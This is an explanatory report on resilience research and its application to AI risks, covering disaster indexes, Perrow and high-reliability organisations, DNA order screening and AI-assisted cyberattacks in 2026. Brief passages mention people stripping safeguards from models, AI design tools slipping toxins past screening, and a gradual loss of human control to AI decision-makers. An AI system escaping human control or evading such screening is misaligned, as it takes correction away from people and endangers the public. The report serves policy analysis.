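Bakkensen and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing five American indexes, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, with disaster outcomes in ten southeastern states between 2000 and 2012. They used more than 67,000 records, each covering one disaster in one county, which together accounted for $170 billion in damage and 3,394 deaths. They adjusted for differences between counties, such as the number of disasters each had suffered and the property or people at risk.

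Four of the five indexes had the expected relationship with property damage, and three had it with deaths. The exception for damage was BRIC, where counties with higher resilience scores suffered more damage. Even with the severity of each event included, the models explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in damage. The scores may help a government compare large groups of counties, but they do little to predict how a particular county will fare in a particular storm.

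This test also measured losses rather than recovery, and *Beyond wind and rainfall* has the same limitation. It found that community risk conditions before Hurricane Helene strongly predicted which counties had deaths in the storm, but the national index it used combines resilience with social vulnerability and expected losses. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the disaster agency responsible for that index had no system for learning whether the index helped its users.

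Direct evidence on recovery comes mostly from Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in 2005. *The Development of Metrics For Community Resilience to Natural Disasters* (Burton, 2012) found that recovery along the Mississippi coast varied with geography, the local economy, the condition of housing, and residents' social ties and characteristics. *A value-focused thinking approach to measure community resilience* (2024), which reviews such studies, reports that combined scores were statistically significant predictors of communities' recovery from Katrina. These findings support the idea that traits measured in advance matter, but evidence from one storm cannot establish whether those traits would also matter in a pandemic or a long power cut.

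### What makes a system resilient, and the price

An index lists traits that tend to accompany resilience, but engineers and managers need to know what to build. Seven mechanisms for resilience recur across ecology, engineering and emergency planning, and each involves a trade-off.

| Mechanism | How it helps | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Other parts take over when one fails | Paying for staff and equipment that mostly stand idle |
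| Diversity | A single fault does not stop everything | Higher costs for purchasing, training and repair |
| Separate modules | Damage stays in one part | Parts find it harder to share resources |
| Loose coupling | Stocks and slack time absorb delays | Storage costs and slower output |
| Fast detection | The response begins while damage is small | Monitoring costs and false alarms |
| Practised response | People already know their tasks | Staff time, and habits that may not fit the next crisis |
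| Learning | The next shock does less harm | Someone suffers the first failure and has to admit mistakes |

Spare capacity adds much less resilience without diversity, because a single cause can disable all the spares. Suppose two backup generators each have a 1% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency out of 10,000. If the generators also share a design fault that has a 0.5% chance of stopping both, they will fail together in about one emergency out of 200. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the tsunami of March 2011 disabled nearly all the emergency generators, many of which were in basements.

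Money can also serve as spare capacity. The Belfer Center's *Bounce Back Better* (2024) found that American counties with sustained growth after a disaster were in states with reserve funds about 6% larger than those of states where recovery lagged. The difference is modest, and states with bigger reserves may be better run in other ways.

Holling describes a classic experiment in which predatory mites hunted plant-eating mites in a small enclosure. When both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more widely. When the experimenters added barriers that slowed movement without stopping it, the two populations persisted, because mites could recolonise areas where they had died out. Splitting a power grid into islands contains a blackout in the same way, but an island with no connection to the others cannot import electricity when its own plants fail.

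Faster detection can reduce the total loss more than proportionally. If a fault lowers performance by 10 points a day until someone notices it, and repairs then restore 10 points a day, the total loss is 160 point-days when the fault is noticed after four days. It is 40 when the fault is noticed after two, because early detection shortens the decline and leaves less to repair.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience over anticipation

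The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument for spending on such general abilities when nobody knows what the danger will be. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing particular dangers) with resilience (the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear). A society can imagine far more dangers than it will ever face. If it defends itself against each one, it spends most of the money on dangers that never occur and has less left for the one it did not foresee. Wealth, knowledge and organisational skill, by contrast, are useful in almost any crisis.

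Suppose a government has $100 million. A specific defence costs $10 million and prevents 90% of the harm from one hazard, while a general emergency service costs $100 million and prevents 40% of the harm from any hazard. If one of 15 equally likely hazards will strike, ten specific defences prevent 60% of the expected harm and are the better choice. With 50 equally likely hazards, they prevent only 18%. The general service is better when there are 23 or more possible hazards.

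Wildavsky also objected to requiring people to prove a technology safe before using it. People discover many dangers and remedies through trial and error, so a rule that permits no errors also stops the learning that would have made later attempts safer. Vaccines and new drugs would never have reached patients under such a rule.

He still recommended anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, and advised relying more on resilience as either condition weakens. The argument also assumes that errors are small, visible and survivable. People cannot do better next time if they cannot recover from the first error. Asbestos fits none of these assumptions well, because the diseases it causes usually take decades to appear, and millions of people had breathed the dust by then.

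### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that people could manage every technology by learning from its failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack in which to stop a failure from spreading. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down the others. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that its operators can usually see what has gone wrong.

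A nuclear power station has both properties. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light seemed to show that the valve was shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor alone. A plant with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and 161,700 sets of three, far more than anyone can rehearse.

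Safety devices are an imperfect remedy because each one adds a component that can interact with the rest. Tight coupling requires strict central procedures because there is no time to improvise, but complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Perrow's theory to AI agents, which companies are adding to systems that are already complex and tightly coupled.

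### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant. All of these organisations operated hazardous, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents.

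Their observations answer Perrow's dilemma. A carrier follows strict rank and procedure in quiet periods, but when aircraft are landing every minute or so, whoever knows most about the immediate problem makes the decisions. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, several people watch the same operation, and commanders reward sailors who report their own mistakes. On this view, practised responses and learning can make up for a design that leaves little slack.

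The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found many close calls, including some that safety measures had caused. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

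The evidence cannot settle the dispute because disasters are rare under either theory. A plant with a 2% chance of a disaster each year would more likely than not go 30 years without one. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, since he could say of any safe organisation that its accident has not happened yet. But the carriers' methods depend on conditions many organisations lack. Crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and learn within seconds whether a landing went well, and the navy can afford to employ many people. An organisation working with new and changing technology would do better to follow Perrow's advice on design, by simplifying connections and adding slack, than to count on matching a carrier's discipline.

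### Bad systems and unfair burdens

Resilience isn't always desirable. The scrub that replaces African grassland is highly resilient, so ranchers can't easily get rid of it. A corrupt government may survive one crisis after another. Gandhi and colleagues describe a tension between coping, which preserves an existing system, and adaptation, which may require replacing it.

Specifying what should survive can ease the tension. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025) describes a classification of resilience by whether a system keeps or changes its structure and its function. A town on a flood plain could rebuild the same houses after every flood, or it could move uphill and keep housing its people safely. Rebuilding does better on the resilience integral if it restores normal service sooner, even though the next flood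 will destroy the houses again.

The other objection is that officials praise people for enduring harm that someone else should have prevented. Most of the flooding in New Orleans after Katrina followed the failure of levees and floodwalls that the federal government had built. Posters in the city later quoted the lawyer Tracie Washington: "Stop calling me resilient." She complained that calling people resilient gave others permission to harm them further. Governments do have an incentive to expect residents to cope, because they can then spend less on levees, while the residents bear the lost wages, damaged homes and ill health.

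Average recovery times can hide how long some households wait. If 90% of households get their electricity back after two days and the other 10% wait 30 days, the average is a tolerable-sounding 4.8 days, but the slowest 10% account for 63% of all the days without power. Reporting recovery separately by neighbourhood and income would reveal this. Requiring the utility to compensate each household for each day without power would give it a reason to reconnect the last ones sooner.

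## Building societal resilience to AI

Most efforts to make advanced AI safer change the AI itself, by limiting what developers build, who can use it or which requests it answers. Building societal resilience instead means making institutions, infrastructure and communities better able to cope with harm from AI. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for this in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They expected controls on AI systems to become less effective as more people learned to build them. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, or steal one that its developer meant to keep private. Safeguards can also block legitimate uses, since a filter that stops a model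 from explaining virology to terrorists also stops it from helping medical students.

They therefore recommended adding adaptation, their term for measures that reduce the harm from AI without changing what it can do or who has it. The same division exists in climate policy, between cutting emissions and building sea walls.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation addresses the last three.

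The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends convincing personal emails to trick particular people. Here the criminal uses a language model to write to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's files and sells its designs to a foreign state.

| Type of measure | What it reduces | In the phishing case |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Dangerous uses | Keep employees' contact details private, and punish offenders |
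| Defend | The share of uses that succeed | Train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | The damage when one succeeds | Keep misleading documents among the real ones |

The effects of the three types multiply:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose criminals attack a company 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the company $1 million, for a total loss of $20 million. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the loss falls to $2.5 million. To do as well with defence alone, the company would have to stop seven out of eight attacks that would otherwise succeed. But if AI then lets criminals make ten times as many attacks, the loss rises to $25 million even with all three measures in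 place, more than the original $20 million.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures share no weakness. An intruder with an administrator's password could switch off the warnings, approve access to the files and find out which documents are fake.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same scheme to election manipulation, where the remedies include rerunning the vote, and to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The remedies are least convincing for loss of control, because they assume that people can still take power away from the AI systems.

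### The cycle of adaptation

Measures have to change as AI does, so Bernardi and colleagues add a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the suitable ones into practice and measure how well they work.

They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle, which is narrower than the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them.

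The measurement in the third step matters because sensible precautions can have little effect. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. An organisation that found such a small effect could move money from training to precautions that do not depend on everyone's vigilance, such as restricting access to files.

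Societies can take a long time to complete the cycle. They took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI's role in a harm is often harder to trace than tobacco's role in cancer.

### Assessing countries and companies

To start the cycle, a government needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (SCAF) in 2025 for this purpose. It groups indicators under three headings:

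- vulnerability, meaning lasting conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services;
- coping capacity, meaning what it can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine;
- adaptive capacity, meaning longer-term policies such as training security specialists.

The trial assessment of Australia identified possible improvements in medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of chemical and biological materials, and the government's own cybersecurity. The team found a detailed international index for health emergencies but no equally useful one for cybersecurity. One suggested proxy for the number of security professionals is how many people use GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but that figure could rise without the country gaining anyone who can stop an attack.

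In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) reversed the framework to examine how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's resilience. They wrote 16 indicators, including whether a company can halt its agents quickly, repairs the harm they cause and reports incidents publicly. They then searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

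Microsoft's documents covered resilience best where it also helps the company's products, for example by giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing agents' capabilities and selling security software. They were weaker on commitments that could hurt its business, such as fixed limits on risk, a duty to shut agents down in an emergency and remedies for people harmed. Many high-risk uses required only an internal notification, and the company's guidance left much of the responsibility for safe use to customers.

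Counting passages alone would have given a different impression. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, the most of any indicator, and repairing errors had 15, yet Simons and colleagues found firm commitments lacking in both. Anyone who automates such assessments could easily mistake discussion of a problem for a promise to deal with it. The study covers only one company's public statements, and nobody has tested whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents.

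### Four functions and little evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. It sorts measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards.

| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack | AI-generated fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Ask for more than a password | Teach people what AI can fake |
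| Absorb | Trace contacts and quarantine | Isolate infected systems and run on spares | Detect and label fakes |
| Recover | Use stockpiled vaccines and medicines | Rebuild from offline copies | Notify people and issue corrections |
| Adapt | Strengthen international biosecurity rules | Learn from reported incidents | Make those responsible legally liable |

These examples come from experience with threats that did not involve AI, and researchers have hardly studied how well such measures work against threats that do. Measures in one sector can also fail because of problems in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports were ready to operate fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline employees could not get to work by road or rail.

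### Proposals from 2026

*A Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers*, by three researchers with support from the Montreal AI institute Mila, is for governments that cannot estimate how likely or severe a harm will be. According to its presentation in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, the guide recommends reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and preserving the capacity to adapt.

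A ministry that uses AI to process welfare claims could keep enough trained staff to handle urgent claims by hand, run pensions on a separate system so that one fault does not stop both services, and sign contracts that let it change AI suppliers. It would still have to decide which weakness to fix first, and could do so by comparing the options across many possible futures, as in Robust Decision Making.

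Delay makes such measures more expensive. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé cite OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on American critical infrastructure, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue for building in resilience before AI is so deeply embedded that problems become too costly to fix. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

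Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs power, water and telecommunications. Suppose a grid operator relies on an AI model to restart power stations after a blackout. If the blackout also cuts off the data centre that runs the model, the operator cannot use the model it needs to restore power. A backup power supply and staff who have practised a manual restart would solve the problem. But Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in, and an operator cannot quickly rehire and retrain a team during a blackout.

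### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson argues that resilience could help governments win a race to develop AI, though those that see AI as a race may regard resilience as a distraction. The first country or company to develop advanced AI would collect the benefits over many years, and accidents, misuse and social disruption would reduce those benefits. A rival that started later but managed these problems better could end up benefiting more.

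Jackson describes four futures. In all four, AI brings large benefits, but the amount of damage it does varies. In an illustration of the middle two, the runner-up's costs are 5% lower than the winner's. The table extends that illustration to all four futures, using invented benefits and costs and a five-year head start for the winner.

| Future | Yearly benefit | Winner's yearly cost | Winner's net | Runner-up's net | When the runner-up is ahead in total |
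|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Large net benefit | 100 | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 2. Small net benefit | 100 | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
| 3. Small net cost | 100 | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | From the start |
| 4. Large net cost | 100 | 200 | −100 | −90 | From the start, but both lose |

If B is the yearly benefit, C the winner's yearly cost and d the head start in years, the runner-up catches up in the first two futures after

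d × (B − 0.95C) ÷ 0.05C years

A small advantage in resilience therefore matters a great deal when the damage from AI is close to its benefits, and hardly at all when the damage is small. The calculation also favours the runner-up by assuming that resilience costs nothing, that the winner never copies it, and that the runner-up suffers no harm before adopting AI. Jackson himself expects damage to spread across borders in the worse futures, so a country could be harmed by other countries' AI before it received any benefits.

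The argument may still be useful politically. Jackson finds that the main American and Chinese strategies mention AI risks but do not present managing them as a source of national advantage. A minister who would not fund safety for its own sake might fund it to help the economy lose less to accidents than rival economies do.

### What funders have committed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several commitments.

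| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience |
| OpenAI | $50 million | AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity |
| Anthropic | $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to £4 million | Grants of up to £200,000 for protecting societal systems |
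| Microsoft and OpenAI | $2 million | Work such as marking AI-generated media and educating the public |

When OpenAI announced the largest pledge, $25 billion, in October 2025, it named societal resilience and health research as the two main causes and did not say how the foundation would divide the money. But Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, describes the whole sum as money for societal resilience.

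The other sums are tiny compared with investment in AI itself. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, has pledges of $500 billion over four years, or about $2 million every eight minutes.

It is also hard to tell what counts as spending on resilience. Woollaston heard from more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on what "AI resilience" means. A backup team may use the term to mean restoring files that an AI agent has deleted, while a governance team may mean having evidence to show regulators. Funders could avoid some of this confusion by paying for results that outsiders can check, such as the number of hospitals that can work for a week without their main computer system.

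### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Few laboratories make long pieces of DNA themselves. Scientists usually send the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. When a company screens an order, software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff review any match. The company also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. For Bernardi and colleagues, screening would be an avoidance measure, because someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model may still be unable to buy the DNA needed to act on it.

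Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen their orders. The group has estimated that they account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. An attacker needs only one company with weak checks, so this figure does not measure the share of attackers that screening would stop.

Checks can be weak even at companies that screen orders. In a test published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in coordination with the FBI, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 supplied them.

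AI tools for designing proteins have opened another gap in biosecurity screening. They can alter a toxin's sequence so much that screening software no longer recognises it, even though the protein might still work. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that screening programs missed many such variants. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The team relied on computer predictions of which variants would work and did not make the proteins, so the share of working toxins that still get through is uncertain.

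Some laboratories now print DNA on their own benchtop machines, which bypasses the companies that screen orders. Manufacturers could build the same checks into the machines, and governments could make screening compulsory for both. Even perfect screening would not stop the theft of a pathogen from a laboratory or prevent a natural outbreak. Disease surveillance and medical stockpiles would help in all of these cases.

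### Cyber defence

Cyber defence has more layers. Suppose criminals try to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, may keep them out. If they get in, a network divided into segments can confine them to one part while spare systems keep the wards running. The hospital can rebuild from offline copies of its data without paying. If it reports what happened, other hospitals can close the same gap. But backups cannot undo the harm to patients whose records the criminals have copied.

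AI can strengthen these defences. In 2025, Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which looks for unknown software flaws, reportedly helped foil an attempt to exploit one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding work to automatically translate old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents a common class of memory errors. But attackers can use similar tools to find flaws first, and researchers do not know whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

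Resilience to cyberattacks depends heavily on how fast organisations repair software flaws. Suppose attackers need 30 days after a flaw is announced to work out how to exploit it, and a company needs 20 days to install the repair. The company is safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the company is exposed for 18 days, even though it installs the repair as fast as before.

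Repairs take longest in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Operators keep these machines for decades and may have to stop a plant to update them. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) warns that attackers using AI are targeting industrial controllers too fast for traditional defences to keep up. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, and its 18 recommendations to the US government include stronger basic security and AI-assisted defence. The coalition represents security vendors, which would gain from more spending, but its concern about slow repairs is well founded.

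### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks by people using AI agents tested these defences in autumn 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

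This suggests that known defences work but too few organisations use them. Losses could still be serious. Even if good practice stops 99% of attacks, a rise from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 would increase the number of successful attacks from 10 to 100. The centre could assess only the attacks it knew about, which may have been the less skilful ones.

Figures from Japan suggest that many defences failed. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that rate, the total for October would have been about 1,600, at least eight times the monthly figure in spring. Investigators think that many of the breaches involved AI, but the count does not show how many. It may also overstate the number of separate attacks, since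 a breach at one supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

The British and Japanese evidence from the autumn is mostly about resistance, or keeping attackers out. It is much less useful for judging recovery, because neither the centre's judgement nor the regulator's count covers how long victims took to restore their services or how much they lost.

Defence can also cause disruption, as Perrow's theory of accidents would predict. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and hasty repairs can break working systems. The US director of national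 intelligence blamed such repairs for the agency's outage. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI, so it would be wrong to attribute all the outages to hurried patching.

A company can reduce the danger of a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If it had started with 1% of them, it might have found the fault after about 85,000 crashes. But testing in stages also gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws an update is meant to fix. A water company might reasonably update its internet-facing email server within hours but test a change to its pump controllers for a week, if it can disconnect the controllers from the network in the meantime.

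### Paying for unproven measures

The effect of many resilience measures does not depend on whether AI was involved. An offline backup restores a hospital's records whether a person or a language model wrote the malicious software. This partly answers sceptics, who can reasonably ask why governments should pay for measures that nobody has shown to work against AI.

Governments can also test many measures cheaply before a disaster. Regulators can place disguised orders for DNA, as the MIT researchers did, and hospitals can switch off their main systems for a day to see whether the backups work. Public education campaigns about AI are harder to evaluate, because people may do well in a quiz and still believe a convincing fake. A government could run those campaigns in a few regions first and compare scam losses there with losses elsewhere.

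Defenses that work against small attacks may not work against much larger ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that resilience improves through repeated attempts but that opportunities to make them are few. It therefore calls on governments and companies to learn as much as possible from present-day incidents, such as the current wave of cyberattacks, before more serious ones occur.

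### Benefits that everyone shares

Even proven measures may go unfunded, because the organisation that pays receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a service that shares warnings about cyberattacks costs $10 million a year and saves 1,000 hospitals $50,000 each. The hospitals would save $50 million in total, but none would set up the service alone, and each would prefer the others to pay for it.

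*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that researchers had predicted some prominent AI incidents of the past year and had known for years how to reduce the danger, but that market incentives were not enough to prevent them. Societies therefore cannot leave the spread of good practice to the market, even when the knowledge exists.

Governments have ways to change this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions tax credits, public purchasing and advance commitments to buy a product if someone develops it, as well as liability and insurance. In the hospital case, a health ministry could pay for the service or charge every hospital $10,000. Competing aircraft manufacturers already pool accident data, and Mengesha's proposed registry of crisis plans would similarly require organisations to share information they might prefer to keep private.

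### Who should pay

Developers might welcome spending on resilience because it shifts attention and costs away from them. Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience can make the spread of AI seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers currently bear only some of the potential costs of the risks they create. If a developer saves $10 million by skipping a safeguard and hospitals then have to spend $30 million on extra security, the developer gains even though society as a whole loses $20 million.

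Abandoning resilience would not solve this, because hospitals need protection from models that already exist, including open-weight models that nobody can recall. Governments can instead decide separately who builds the defences and who pays for them. Hospitals and water companies could build them, since they know their own systems best, and AI developers could cover part of the cost.

Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm, but a victim would have to show which model an attacker used, and the illegal resale of access makes that difficult. A levy on developers' revenue would not require this proof, but careful and careless companies would pay the same rate unless it depended on independent safety audits.

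Voluntary funding has a different weakness. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a disaster that ruined the company would also leave the foundation with much less to spend on recovery. If a government had collected a levy beforehand and kept it in a separate fund, that money would still be available.

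## Risks that cross borders

A country can strengthen its own hospitals and power grid and still suffer from a failure abroad. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious software in an update to a tax program that many firms operating in Ukraine used. The software, NotPetya, spread from computer to computer through those firms' networks, partly by using a copy of a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and failed to keep secret. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, and lorries queued outside port terminals on several continents, delaying goods for customers whose own computers were not infected. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The harm crossed borders through shared infrastructure, contagion, copied technology and supply chains.

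AI adds to the infrastructure that countries share. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, cites Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. Bailey warned finance ministers that an exploited weakness in one widely used AI model or cloud provider could spread rapidly through the financial system.

### Weakest links and single providers

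Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw behind the stolen tool three months before NotPetya. But the software also collected passwords, so one unrepaired computer could expose repaired ones on the same network. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If x is the protection each of n members provides, then

protection for all = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Suppose companies in four countries sell synthetic DNA, and their checks stop 95%, 95%, 90% and 40% of dangerous orders. A criminal who knows this will order from the fourth country and has a 60% chance of success. That chance stays the same if the first three countries improve their checks to 99%, but it falls to 20% if they pay for better checks in the fourth and raise its figure to 80%. Smallpox eradication also depended on the weakest country, because the disease could have returned from any country where it survived. The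 last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

For other dangers, one capable member can protect everyone:

protection for all = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Suppose a vaccine costs $2 billion to develop and is worth $5 billion to one large country and $500 million to each of nine small ones. The large country will develop it even if the others pay nothing. If ten equal countries each valued it at $950 million, the total value would still be $9.5 billion, but no country would pay for it alone.

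For many problems in between, protection depends on what all countries do together. Greenhouse gas emissions are an example, and cooperation on cutting them may depend heavily on whether countries know where the danger begins.

### The threshold experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in 50 groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pool and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool held fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could end up owing money.

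Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. They then chose their actual contributions, once and anonymously. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only a range of equally likely values, from which a computerised wheel later picked the threshold.

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
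|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the pool | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

In the 145–155 range, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three wider ranges, only one of 30 groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

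The second column explains the collapse. When players know the threshold, the pool is either full or not, and a player who withholds the last chip costs everyone €15. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a range W chips wide, each further chip lowers the chance of the loss by only 1/W. Buying one more expensive chip then pays only if

0.05 + 15 ÷ W ≥ 1

which means that W can be at most 15.8. The results changed sharply between widths of 10 and 20, as this formula predicts.

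The groups with the widest range would still have gained from cooperating. If all ten players had bought every chip, each would have finished with €30, compared with €20 if they had bought only the cheap ones. But a player who then held back the ten expensive chips would have gained about €8 on average, because the other nine would have borne most of the extra risk.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss has much less effect. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, its average is still €15, so the chip that completes the pool is worth as much as before to anyone who goes by averages. Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier experiment, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, that this kind of uncertainty did not reduce cooperation. Barrett had reasoned that when countries know the threshold and the loss is large enough, the prospect of that loss in effect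 enforces their agreement. An uncertain threshold weakens that enforcement because each country's contribution then makes little difference to the outcome.

### From students to governments

Governments negotiate repeatedly and can see what others have done. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment designed to reflect this, in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of what they had left.

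| What players knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 | 90% |
| $0–240 | 42% |
| $0–240, narrowed to $84–156 halfway through | 38% |
| $0–240, narrowed to $108–132 halfway through | 61% |

Uncertainty did less damage here than in the single-round game. The more precise warning raised contributions significantly, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Most groups given the more precise warning aimed for only about $120. Another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed that much.

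These experiments are good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can undermine cooperation, but poor evidence of how much uncertainty governments could tolerate. The players were equals with little at stake, and they could not punish anyone. The limit of 15.8 also depends on the prices and losses Barrett and Dannenberg chose. If the loss were €150, the limit would be about 158, and full cooperation could last even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

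That matters for AI, where some people expect losses far greater than the cost of caution. By this reasoning, governments that all expected a catastrophe that large could cooperate without knowing where the danger begins. But the players knew that a threshold existed and agreed on the average loss, while governments don't agree on either for AI. A government that expects a small loss has little reason to contribute, so disagreement about the size of the loss can still prevent cooperation.

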